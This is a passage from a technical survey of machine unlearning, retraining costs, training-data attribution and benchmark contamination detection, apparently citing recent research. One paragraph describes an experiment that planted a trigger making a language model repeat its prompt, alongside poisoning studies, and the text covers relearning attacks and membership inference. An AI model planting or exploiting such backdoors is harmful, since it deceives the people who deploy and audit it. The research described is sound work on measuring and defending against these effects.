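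Their test avoids reteaching the facts it measures. They unlearned five groups of 157 unrelated facts, trained the model on four of the groups, and tested it on the fifth. If accuracy on the fifth group returns, the facts must have been in the weights already. With an eight-billion-weight Llama model and three unlearning methods, accuracy on facts from pretraining, such as the years of historical events, returned to at least 88 percent of what the original model reached after the same training.

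For two of the three methods, however, accuracy on invented birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning, recovered to less than 35 percent of the original model's. A model that had never trained on the birthdays reached 31.2 percent accuracy at best, so these methods seem to have left little that the test could recover. Deeb and Roger therefore warn that benchmarks based on fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from pretraining. They also note that the test could miss facts if a method hid each one in a different part of the model.

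### Imitating a model that never saw the data

Unlearning methods may fail such tests simply because they don't match the retrained model's outputs well enough. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this by training models to imitate a retrained model directly. They used two tasks:

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 100 million weights | 300 million weights |
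| Ability to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Ability to remove | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Original model's training | 2 billion tokens, half of them Korean | 1,000 updates, about 100 million tokens |
| Relearning test | 500 updates, about 8 million tokens | 500 updates, about 2 million tokens |

For each task, they trained a copy of the original model to match the retrained model's next-token probabilities on both the wanted and the unwanted material, a method called distillation. They trained a new model with random starting weights the same way. In both cases, the difference from the retrained model's outputs fell almost to zero.

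Lee and colleagues then trained all the models on the removed material at ten learning rates, checking their progress every five updates. At every learning rate, the copy of the original model recovered Korean, or multiplication and division, much faster than the retrained model did, while the model that started from random weights relearned at about the same pace as the retrained model. The two imitators had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference must come from the weights they started with.

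Imitation can leave old knowledge in place because its training signal depends only on outputs. In the two-weight model, training stops as soon as a × b equals 1, whatever the values of a and b. Lee gives a similar explanation for language models in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, arguing that the same weights support many abilities, that suppressing one changes the weights little, and that later training only has to reconnect what is already there. Lee admits having no formal argument that this must happen, but doubts that any method that uses little compute can remove an ability robustly.

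Developers rarely have a retrained model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues also distilled models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. New models trained on their outputs relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as the retrained model. The results were weaker when the teacher had unlearned badly. Distillation took as many updates as the original pretraining, but the developer had to label less than 0.01 percent of the pretraining data as wanted or unwanted. Filtering requires labelling all of it.

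To reduce the computation, they damaged the unlearned model instead of starting from nothing:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random weights.

UNDO damages a model by an amount set by two parameters, α and β, then repairs it by distillation until it regains about 95 percent of its teacher's performance on the material it should keep. Setting α to 0 leaves the model unchanged, and setting both parameters to 1 resets it completely. With more damage, the model relearned the unwanted material more slowly, but the repair took longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining and used 60 to 80 percent of the compute.

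The evidence is weaker for a larger model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to the two-billion-weight Gemma-2-2B and tested it on WMDP, but could repair it with only 0.015 percent as many tokens as its original training used. With α at 0.25, relearning slowed, but accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 55 to 49 percent. With α at 0.6, which had worked well on the small models, accuracy fell to 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. At the milder setting, UNDO balanced robustness against general ability about as well as existing methods.

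Some later papers report progress without distillation. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) lowered accuracy after relearning by also targeting minor components of a model's internal activity. *RepSelect* (2026) reduced the probability of unwanted answers, measured after a relearning test, by 4 to 40 times as much as the best competing method. This held across three models and five datasets, with general knowledge scores within 2 points of the original. These results count against the strongest form of Lee's pessimism, but beating other methods by a wide margin doesn't show that a model relearns as slowly as a retrained one.

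### The retrained model as the control

A model that never saw Korean will also learn some if someone trains it on Korean. The useful quantity is therefore the unlearned model's head start:

head start = updates the retrained model needs − updates the unlearned model needs.

A head start of zero means that the unlearned model matches the retrained model on this measure. A negative head start means that the unlearned model is harder to teach than a model that never saw the material. Some developers would welcome that, but it isn't retrain equivalence. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) includes this comparison in its test of unlearning metrics, which requires that a metric's score rise no faster during relearning for an unlearned model than for the retrained model.

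Yong and colleagues ran such a comparison on their image classifiers. They trained each model on five pictures of the forgotten class until it recognised at least 90 percent of unseen pictures of that class.

| Model | Runs that recovered | Passes through the data | Accuracy on other classes at recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
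| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

Selective Synaptic Dampening and POUR-D, which works on internal activity, both left the model with a clear head start in relearning the forgotten class. The SCRUB model seemed to recover even faster, but its accuracy on the other classes was zero, so it had probably begun to give every picture the forgotten label. Of these methods, Amnesiac left internal activity least similar to the retrained model's, and its model never recovered the class. These results suggest that a mismatch in activity predicts relearning speed poorly, but the evidence is weak because each method had only three runs.

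The control also has to match the unlearned model in everything except the deleted data. In the language experiment by Lee and colleagues, the retrained model had trained on half as many tokens as the original, which might slow its learning for reasons unrelated to Korean. Their arithmetic experiment is better controlled because they replaced the removed problems with English text and kept the number of updates the same, and it showed the same pattern.

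*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) is a careful example of such controls in speech recognition. Its models were trained on one language and then switched to another, to imitate children adopted from abroad. After 4,000 updates on French, a model's accuracy on German had fallen to 25.9 percent, compared with 25.4 percent when the audio was random. Yet such models relearned their first language 14 percent faster than models new to it. The advantage also held against models first trained on a related language, so general practice with similar sounds couldn't explain all of it. Replacing the earliest layers with those of a model that lacked the early training removed at least a significant part of the advantage.

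Familiarity with the form of a question is another possible confound. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) found that a model relearned associations faster than it learned new ones with matched exposure, with an average advantage of 0.177 nats. Associations first trained with a wrong answer showed no clear advantage, so the effect seems to come from the content of the association rather than the form of the question.

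The retrained model can remain the standard despite these results, since it supplies the baseline for answers, activity and relearning speed. On *TOFU*, Yang and Yeung tried replacing this baseline with questions about facts that no model had learned. Their test rejected every unlearned model, because even the retrained model could partly infer the forgotten answers from the style of the other answers. They also found that independently retrained models could differ by 0.8 to 2.9 nats on individual facts, depending on the model family, so a small gap between an unlearned model and one retrained model isn't evidence that unlearning failed.

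Matching the retrained model's outputs isn't enough to show that an unlearned model meets the standard. A company that publishes the weights or keeps training the model also needs to know how quickly further training would bring back the deleted material.

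## What retraining costs and what can stand in for it

Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, go into the prediction, and the other four go into working out how to adjust the weights. A model with 1.5 billion weights that trains on 210 billion tokens therefore needs

6 × 1.5 billion × 210 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²¹ operations.

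A GPU that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 55 days to train the model once. Retraining it without some chosen data takes about as long, and retraining on a hundred different subsets takes 1.9 × 10²³ operations. Chen and colleagues used more than a hundred runs, training 300 models for each size of deletion to calculate linear datamodeling scores. Measuring leave-one-out effects takes a separate run for every example. If an example is a passage of 2,000 tokens, there are 105 million examples, and the runs take about 2 × 10²⁹ operations in total.

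Randomness in training increases the compute needed. Detecting an average effect of 0.01 in a loss that varies by 0.05 across seeds takes 784 unpaired runs, which would require 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations for this model.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The New York Times has put the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly an octillion (10²⁷) operations, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). Retraining Astra once would take as much compute as training the 1.5-billion-weight model 500,000 times. The most expensive runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's chart in *The price of the frontier*, so retraining on a hundred subsets would cost tens of billions.

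### Using each run for many examples

Leave-one-out retraining is wasteful because each retrained model provides information about only one example. Datamodels avoid this. A researcher trains models on many random subsets of the data, records the measurement for each, and fits a formula that predicts the measurement from the list of examples used. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, use the common linear form:

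predicted measurement = sum of τᵢ over every example i in the subset.

Here τᵢ is the amount that example i contributes. If each subset contains half the data, each example is missing from half the models, so the same runs help estimate every τᵢ. Feldman and Zhang used their 2,000 ImageNet models in much the same way. The researcher can also save the models and later fit a new formula for a different measurement.

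The formula has one unknown for each training example, so ordinary regression needs at least as many trained models as examples. Researchers can train fewer if they assume most examples contribute almost nothing. Deleting data may also affect a model trained on half the data differently from one trained on all of it.

Adding up separate contributions is a further approximation. For the three-point line, suppose we add a constant to the formula and fit the formula to the slopes from the full data and from each pair of points. The formula then gives (3,6) a contribution of 0.64 and (2,2) a contribution of −0.26, so it predicts that removing both will lower the slope by 0.39. The slope actually falls by 0.64, because once (3,6) is gone, the other two points each give a slope of 1 and removing (2,2) changes nothing.

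### Repeating only part of the training

SISA, a method that Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021, reduces the computation needed to delete an example by changing the original training. The developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers by voting or averaging. Deleting an example then requires retraining only the model whose shard contained it. The developer can also train on each shard in slices and save the model before adding each slice, so that retraining starts from the last copy that had not seen the example.

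If each of the three points is its own shard, the three models have slopes of 1, 1 and 2, with an average of 1.33. To delete (3,6), the developer discards the third model, which leaves an average of 1. Sharded training on the other two points would have given the same result, so the deletion is exact. But before the deletion, the developer had to use a slope of 1.33, while ordinary fitting to all three points gives 1.64.

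With ten shards of equal size, retraining after one deletion takes a tenth of the compute of full retraining, or less with slices. Ten randomly chosen deletions would affect six or seven shards on average, and examples of a common concept would probably be in all ten. A worse problem for language models is that each of the ten models learns from only a tenth of the text, and voting may not make up for that. SISA also can't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

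Restarting from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its optimiser, requires less planning. If a document first appears nine tenths of the way through training, the developer can load a checkpoint from just before that point and repeat the last tenth without the document. For the 1.5-billion-weight model, this takes 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. If training is deterministic, the restarted run ends at exactly the model that a full paired run would have produced, because repeating the same updates from the same state gives the same result. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to rebuild later states of a run from earlier ones.

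Restarting from a checkpoint saves only the training done before the data first appear. For one document at a random position, that is half the run on average. If a thousand documents are scattered at random, the first will typically appear about 0.1 percent of the way in, so restarting saves almost nothing. Restarts are therefore most useful for data that first appear in a late stage, such as annealing.

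A restart also keeps every random choice made before the checkpoint. This suits a question about one particular model. A researcher who used restarts to measure how much retrained models vary would probably underestimate the variation, because the restarts all share the same starting weights and early updates.

### Adding data in place of removing it

To learn how a kind of data affects a model, researchers can add examples of it to a training run and compare the resulting model with one trained without them. If several teams share the run, they can split the cost.

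In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments in one training run. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, on 210 billion tokens, of which the experiments modified 3.7 billion (1.8 percent). One experiment taught the model facts about invented entities, another gave it synthetic mathematics problems, and a third planted a trigger that makes the model repeat its prompt. The control was the existing OLMo-2-1B, which was trained on the same data in the same order, but without the experimental changes. The run took about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations, and ten separate runs would have taken about ten times as many.

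Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies on benchmark contamination, poisoning, forgetting and two kinds of memorisation. All five reproduced the general pattern of the earlier findings, but not the exact numbers. In one, the model completed 74.4 percent of a set of sequences word for word, even though none of them had appeared verbatim in its training data.

Experiments in a shared run can also adjust their data during training. In the experiment on invented entities, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the facts every 1,000 updates, then changed how often they appeared in the remaining data. By the end, the model assigned them an average probability of 0.05, against a target of 0.08, and answered 25 percent of questions about them correctly.

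The main risk is that one experiment changes the result of another. Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if each outcome has the same distribution regardless of which other experiments are in the run. To test this with little compute, they trained a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B for a few steps with about 1 percent of the data replaced by material from a single experiment, then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each experiment, and finally inserted the material from all of them at once.

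They first tried the test on ordinary benchmarks and found the interference they expected. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. They found no significant interference among their own experiments, although the test wasn't suitable for the experiment on completing unseen sequences. Accuracy on 10,000 unrelated benchmark questions was 55.15 percent with the experiments and 55.51 percent without them.

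This is good evidence that ten small and quite different experiments can share a training run. Training for a few steps from a checkpoint might miss interference that builds up slowly, and Bordt and Pawelczyk warn against combining experiments that target similar behaviour or change much of the data. The design also relies on a single seed, a common weakness, although a team can insert a random half of a long list of similar items and compare them with the other half.

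Researchers can use inserted data to answer only questions they planned before training. If a deployed model starts giving dangerous advice about a medicine, its developer will want to know which training documents caused it, but nobody will have trained a matching model without those documents. An earlier experiment with invented medicines might show how often a model must see a claim before repeating it, but it can't identify the source of this advice. Invented facts also have no other sources in the data, whereas a real document may have many near-copies, so removing it may change the model much less than inserting an invented one would.

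### Smaller models as proxies

The substitute that takes the least compute may be to retrain a smaller model and assume that the data affect the larger one in the same way. Khaddaj and colleagues tested this assumption by training language models of different sizes on each of ten datasets. Six came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and selection algorithms chose the other four. On each of six tests, they checked whether the datasets that led to a low loss in a small model also did so in a model with 760 million weights.

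Models with 57 million weights, which used 175 times less compute than the larger model, predicted its results well. Even when a small model did no better than guessing on a test, its loss still varied with the data and could be used to predict which datasets would help the larger model on that test. Results from models with 40 million weights, which used 370 times less compute, still agreed closely with the larger model's on four tests, but less closely on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both ask factual questions.

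Attribution scores also carried over between image classifiers. Khaddaj and colleagues found that on ImageNet, scores calculated from classifiers up to 1,000 times smaller than the largest model had a linear datamodeling score of at least 0.19 for that model, compared with 0.21 for scores calculated from the largest model itself. Using a smaller proxy therefore lost little accuracy, but accuracy was low even without one.

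These results support using small models to choose between whole data sources. They are weaker evidence about removing one author's books, because the ten datasets differed from each other far more than removing those books would change a dataset. The agreement was also less consistent for individual SQuAD questions than for the average over a test.

The size of an effect can also depend on the size of the model. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated their experiments on models with 179 million to 2.7 billion weights and found that the effects generally grew with model size. The mathematics problems produced a reasoning ability only in models with at least 546 million weights, so someone who tested only the smallest model would have concluded that the problems had no effect. A proxy that used 1/175 of the compute of GPT-6 Astra would still need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, 3,000 times as many as the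 1.5-billion-weight model.

### Metagradients for many measurements

MAGIC predicts the effects of small random deletions very accurately without retraining, but it has to go through the training run's states in reverse order, and saving them all takes too much space. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the weights and the two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps for each would take about 18 gigabytes, so saving the state at each of 10,000 updates would take 180 terabytes.

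REPLAY, the algorithm that Engstrom and colleagues developed for this, saves a few states and repeats parts of the training to recover the others. It divides the run into k segments and saves the state at the start of each. Then it takes the last segment, divides that in the same way, and continues until it holds k consecutive states, which it can work through backwards before moving to an earlier part of the run. For T updates,

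states stored ≈ k × logₖ(T)

training runs needed = 1 + logₖ(T).

With 10,000 updates and k = 100, REPLAY stores about 200 states and repeats enough updates to bring the total to three training runs, not counting the differentiation. Chen and colleagues describe the compute required as comparable to that of training, while Ilyas and Engstrom report that it takes three to five times as much compute as training in practice.

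One metagradient pass covers every possible deletion, but for only one measurement, so the loss on a second test question requires another pass. For the small CIFAR-10 classifier, each pass took about 15 minutes on one GPU, so a thousand test images would take about 250 hours. Ilyas and Engstrom found that TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower for a single image, but their running time stays roughly constant as the number of images grows. Metagradients therefore stop being faster somewhere between 20 and 100 measurements.

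MAGE and SPELL, two methods that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2026, estimate derivatives for many measurements from a limited number of passes. They rely on the fact that a weighted sum of measurements is itself a measurement. Suppose a developer has 500 test questions and enough compute for 100 passes. Each pass can find the derivatives of a weighted sum of all 500 losses. The developer then estimates each question's derivatives as the best-fitting mixture of the 100 results. Finding the right mixture requires differentiating through training once more for each pass, this time forwards. The results of that calculation can be used for all 500 questions.

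MAGE chooses the combinations to minimise the total error in the estimated derivatives, so it concentrates on questions that are very sensitive to the training data. SPELL chooses them to maximise the average linear datamodeling score, in which every question counts equally. It estimates how sensitive each question is and gives the most sensitive ones less weight.

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on ResNet-9 and on their 92-million-weight language model fine-tuned on children's stories. The table gives results for 500 test questions and 100 passes. An error of 0 means perfect estimates of the derivatives, and 1 is the error from assuming that no example has any influence. The scores are for random deletions of 1 percent of the data.

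| Method | ResNet-9: error | ResNet-9: score | Language model: error | Language model: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Random combinations | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| One pass for each of 100 questions | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| One pass for each of 500 questions (MAGIC) | 0 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.995 |

With a fifth of the backward passes, SPELL reached about half of MAGIC's score on both models. MAGE recovered the derivatives for ResNet-9 quite accurately overall but scored no better than measuring 100 questions individually, because a few very sensitive questions can account for most of the total error. These methods seem most useful for surveying a large test set, and a developer who has to explain one harmful answer should run a whole backward pass for it.

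*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proposes a method for cases where the developer doesn't yet know which output will need explaining. The heavy computation happens during training, and the developer chooses what to measure afterwards. The method tracks how the model would respond if the weights of all the training examples changed slightly in a random direction, and repeats this for many directions. If the model later produces a picture that resembles an artist's work, the developer can combine the stored results to predict how probable that picture would have been if the model had not trained on the work. The calculation includes second- and higher-order effects, so it can account for overlapping examples, which MAGIC's simple sum cannot.

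The number of directions grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an error of 0.1 requires about 100 times the compute of ordinary training and storage for 100 models, and an error of 0.01 raises both figures to about 10,000. The proof assumes that higher-order effects shrink quickly, which Gunn has checked only in a few experiments with microgpt, a tiny language model. For now the scheme is a theoretical result, and the compute it requires would also be enough for a good deal of actual retraining.

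### Where actual retraining is affordable

This table gives the cost of 100 retrained models, assuming the same GPU speed as before. Small models would run somewhat less efficiently.

| Training to repeat | Operations for one run | GPU hours for 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning 92 million weights on 1 million tokens | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 0.04 |
| Pretraining 57 million weights on 1.1 billion tokens | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 27 |
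| Fine-tuning 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 420 |
| Pretraining 760 million weights on 15 billion tokens | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 4,800 |
| Pretraining 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 130,000 |
| Training GPT-6 Astra | 10²⁷ | 70 billion |

Fine-tuning is feasible at almost any model size. Repeating it 100 times on a model with 100 billion weights takes less compute than pretraining the 1.5-billion-weight model once. Lanyon and colleagues needed ten minutes per run on *TOFU*, so 784 runs would take about 130 hours. Researchers who study fine-tuning data therefore have little excuse for leaving out the retrained model, or for training only one. These figures understate the compute needed for reinforcement learning, because the model also has to generate the answers it learns from.

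However, repeating the fine-tuning removes only what the model learned at that stage. If a patient's record was also in the pretraining data, all 100 models could still reveal it.

A university group can repeat pretraining runs on models of up to somewhat under a billion weights. Khaddaj and colleagues chose 760 million because it was the most their academic budget allowed. A company with 2,000 GPUs could train 100 versions of the 1.5-billion-weight model in about three days.

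Models that were once at the frontier also become easier to retrain as data centres grow. Lee (2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. Retraining GPT-4 once would occupy the site for little more than a day, and doing so a hundred times would take over four months. Microsoft could retrain it a hundred times, but would have to give up a lot of work on newer models.

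No developer is likely to repeat a current frontier run just to measure the effect of some data. Most will train a successor anyway, though, and leaving out a record that a patient has asked them to delete adds almost nothing to the cost of that run. Doing so satisfies the request once the old model is retired. But comparing the two models won't show what the record contributed, because they will also differ in size, design and the rest of their training data.

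## Measuring benchmark contamination against a clean model

When a language model does well on a public test, people who suspect contamination may be asking about exposure, detection or the score effect. Exposure means the test was in the training data, which anyone with the data can check by searching it. Detection means inferring exposure from the model's behaviour. The score effect is the number of points that exposure added, calculated as the model's score minus the score of a clean model trained in the same way without the test. Only the score effect requires a clean model by definition.

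Exposure to test data does not always match its effect on a model's score. As Singh points out, a model may train on a test question without answering it any differently, or its answer may change because it learned a short fact from text that a search for matches would miss.

### Models trained with and without the test

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained a separate model for each level of contamination. They used MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems that require a written solution. The models had 34 to 344 million weights, and their training text contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test. This design avoids the interference that can occur when experiments share a training run, as Bordt and Pawelczyk's did, but the compute it required kept the models small.

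Scores barely changed with up to ten copies of the test in the training text, but jumped to near the maximum at about 100 copies. The test has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies are a large share of the training text, about 2 percent for the largest model and 20 percent for the smallest.

The models had memorised the solutions without learning the mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, accuracy fell to nearly zero, the same level as the clean models.

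Longer solutions are also harder to recite correctly. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 and samples tokens according to their probabilities, it will recite a 100-token solution correctly about 37 percent of the time and a 400-token solution less than 2 percent of the time. In the experiment, switching from always choosing the most likely token to sampling cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

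The loss on the test was much more sensitive than the score. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses at each dose:

loss = E + C₀ × compute^(−α).

Here E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and C₀ and α describe how quickly the loss approaches it. For clean training text, E was 3.59. Almost every model that trained on even one copy of the test had a loss below this, although one copy hardly affected the scores. The estimate of E extrapolates from five small models with one training run each. Part of the drop in loss may come from models learning how MATH solutions are usually written, which they could learn from any similar collection of solutions.

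Further training on fresh text lowered the clean models' loss on the test but raised the loss of heavily contaminated ones, apparently by diluting what they had memorised. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate practice problems helped models that had trained on fewer than ten copies of the test and hurt those that had trained on more.

Wei and colleagues found that much less contamination was enough to affect scores in their *Hubble* models, which have 1 or 8 billion weights. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a question raised accuracy on PopQA, which asks for short facts, and on two multiple-choice tests of common sense. These tests are probably easier to contaminate because a model needs only to reproduce a few words or assign the right option a slightly higher probability than the others. The effects were weaker in models trained on 500 billion tokens, and models trained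 on the inserted text only in the first quarter of training had forgotten it by the end.

When Wei and colleagues left some of a test's questions out of the training data, contaminated *Hubble* models improved little or not at all on those questions. Training a model on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, didn't help it answer the originals.

### Exposure as a treatment

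Singh designed *LeakScale* like a medical trial, with exposure as the treatment. Each of its 2,048 tasks has a unique key and a short program with one value missing. For example, a Python function might keep records that meet a missing threshold, which could be 3, 5, 7 or 9. A private list pairs the key with one of these numbers, and nothing in the task reveals which. Singh ran all four versions of every program to check that exactly one passed all the hidden tests.

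Singh then divided the tasks at random into two halves and trained one adapter on the answers to each half, repeating every training record 32 times. For each task, the score effect is the difference in accuracy between the adapter trained on its answer and the other adapter. Both adapters had the same amount of training, so the score effect excludes the general benefit of fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy in percent and effects in percentage points.

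| Model and task type | Accuracy without exposure | Accuracy with exposure | Effect | Effect on reworded tasks | Effect with data fields renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 24.8 | 28.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7 | 31.9 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25.0 | 35.7 | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0 | 29.2 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

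All twelve effects are too large to be due to the choice of tasks. Unlike the gains on MATH, they also remain when the tasks are reworded, probably because the reworded tasks keep the same key. A model that has learned which value goes with a key can ignore the rest of the task, whereas a memorised MATH solution has no such key.

The results show that exposure can raise scores, but not how many points to subtract from another model's score. Singh applied the adapters at between 0.28 and 0.44 of full strength, and a different setting would probably have given different effects. The experiment also had only one adapter for each half of the tasks, so it can't show how much the effects vary between training runs.

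### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to detect training examples one at a time. The simplest version treats low loss on an example as a sign that the model trained on it. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that this causes many false alarms, because some text is easy for any model to predict.

The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) uses reference models to account for how hard each passage is to predict. The auditor trains many reference models, each on a random half of a large collection of text, so about half of them train on any given passage. Feldman and Zhang used nearly the same design to measure memorisation. For each passage, the auditor compares the audited model's loss with the losses of reference models that trained on the passage and those that didn't.

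Suppose reference models that trained on a passage have an average loss of 2.0 on it, those that didn't average 2.2, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the losses in each group are normally distributed, a loss of 1.9 is about 2.7 times as likely for a model that trained on the passage as for one that didn't. An auditor who started with even odds and measured a loss of 1.9 on the audited model should be 73 percent confident that it trained on the passage.

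Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to test LiRA on language models with 10 million to 1 billion weights (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*). With 128 reference models and a single pass through a normal amount of training text, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training one model for ten passes over the same data raised its AUC to 0.80.

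Even this compute-intensive method is unreliable for single passages. Many passages had close to a 50 percent chance of being classified correctly, so changing the seed could reverse the result. Of the 1,000 passages that LiRA scored as most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were, compared with about 500 expected by chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues note that these weak results may conflict with the clear effect of a single copy of MATH on the loss. Both findings could be right, because Hayes and colleagues judged passages one at a time, while Schaeffer and colleagues averaged the loss over 5,000 problems. Averaging can reveal an effect that is too small to detect reliably in a single problem.

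### How much contamination an audit can miss

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, calculate how quickly this evidence accumulates. Suppose a detector gives every test question a score, such as the model's loss on it. The detector's efficacy is

efficacy = |average score of seen questions − average score of unseen questions| ÷ standard deviation for unseen questions.

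If the model trained on only a fraction of the test, the average score over the whole test shifts by that fraction of the full difference. The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. The strength of the evidence is therefore

exposed fraction × efficacy × √(number of questions).

For an 80 percent chance of detection with a 5 percent rate of false alarms, this product has to be about 2.49, so

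smallest detectable fraction ≈ 2.49 ÷ (efficacy × √(number of questions)).

With an efficacy of 0.5 and 1,000 questions, the smallest detectable fraction is 2.49 ÷ (0.5 × 31.6), or about 16 percent. An audit of this size could therefore easily miss 100 leaked questions. Detecting a 1 percent leak with the same detector would take about 250,000 questions, far more than most benchmarks have.

A better detector helps only up to a point. The efficacy can't exceed the separability, which measures how differently the model behaves on seen and unseen questions:

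separability² = average over unseen questions of (P(behaviour if seen) ÷ P(behaviour if unseen) − 1)².

If the model behaves the same way on both, the separability is zero and no audit of its behaviour can detect the exposure, even if the whole test was in the training data.

The formula for the smallest detectable fraction is an approximation that becomes inaccurate in small audits. When Shihab and colleagues used it to choose how many items to test, all nine audits that passed their validity checks had a 1 to 74 percent chance of detection instead of the intended 80 percent. Simulating the planned test on calibration data gave much better sample sizes. Both methods require questions known to be in the model's training data and comparable ones that are not, and an outsider auditing a commercial model rarely has both.

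Published detection methods are also unreliable in practice. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three of them on 25 models and got the right answer in 201 of 335 cases. In one experiment, they used samples about as large as a benchmark, half of them from the models' training data:

| Method | How it works | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | Compares the suspect text with similar text known to be unseen | 28 of 32 |
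| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Generates its own comparison text | 12 of 32 |
| CoDeC | Checks whether examples from the same dataset lower the model's confidence | 16 of 32 |

CoDeC flagged every sample as contaminated, so it was right exactly half the time. LLM Dataset Inference did well here because the comparison text came from the same source as the suspect text. When the two differ in style or difficulty, the method can flag the suspect text as contaminated even if the model never trained on it. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical detection can't yet replace records of what went into the training data.

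### Clean twins in detection experiments

A clean model can expose false signs of contamination. Shihab and colleagues continued the training of a language model with 160 million weights, mixing in four copies each of 200 questions from SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. They kept another 200 questions out of the training. With each of five seeds, they also trained a clean twin on the same background text in the same order, without any of the questions. They then calculated

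effect = (gap between inserted and held-out questions in the contaminated model) − (the same gap in its clean twin).

The gap is the difference in average loss, scaled by how much the loss normally varies between questions. It was 1.01 for models trained on exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases, 0.44 for copies with the word order shuffled, and −0.01 for answers without the questions.

In the contaminated models alone, the answers appeared to have an effect of about 0.19. The clean twins, which had trained on neither set of questions, showed nearly the same gap, so Shihab and colleagues attribute it to baseline drift. An earlier round with three seeds had also shown an apparent effect, of 0.15. More seeds would have made that estimate more precise, but only the comparison with the clean twins showed that exposure hadn't caused it.

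These numbers measure how easy exposure is to detect, not how many more questions the models answered correctly. The ordering of exact copies, paraphrases and shuffled text is only suggestive, because Shihab and colleagues found acceptable paraphrases for just 138 of the 200 questions.

### Later training in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before answering, and their training usually involves fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with and without half the questions from six benchmarks. A contaminated Qwen model with 7 billion weights averaged 47.2 percent on these benchmarks, compared with 38.4 percent for the clean version.

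Several detection methods worked fairly well at this stage but became less accurate after brief reinforcement learning, even on only clean problems. The contaminated models' score advantage shrank less. After both versions received the same clean training, the contaminated Qwen model was still 5.0 points ahead, and a Llama model kept 6.3 points of its initial 7.4-point lead. An audit of the finished model could therefore miss contamination that still raises its score.

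Wang and colleagues also contaminated models that could already reason well, in a final training step. Most detection methods then did little better than guessing. The contaminated models had also become more confident on similar questions they hadn't been trained on, so their results on the two sets of questions looked much the same.

### What a clean model may have seen

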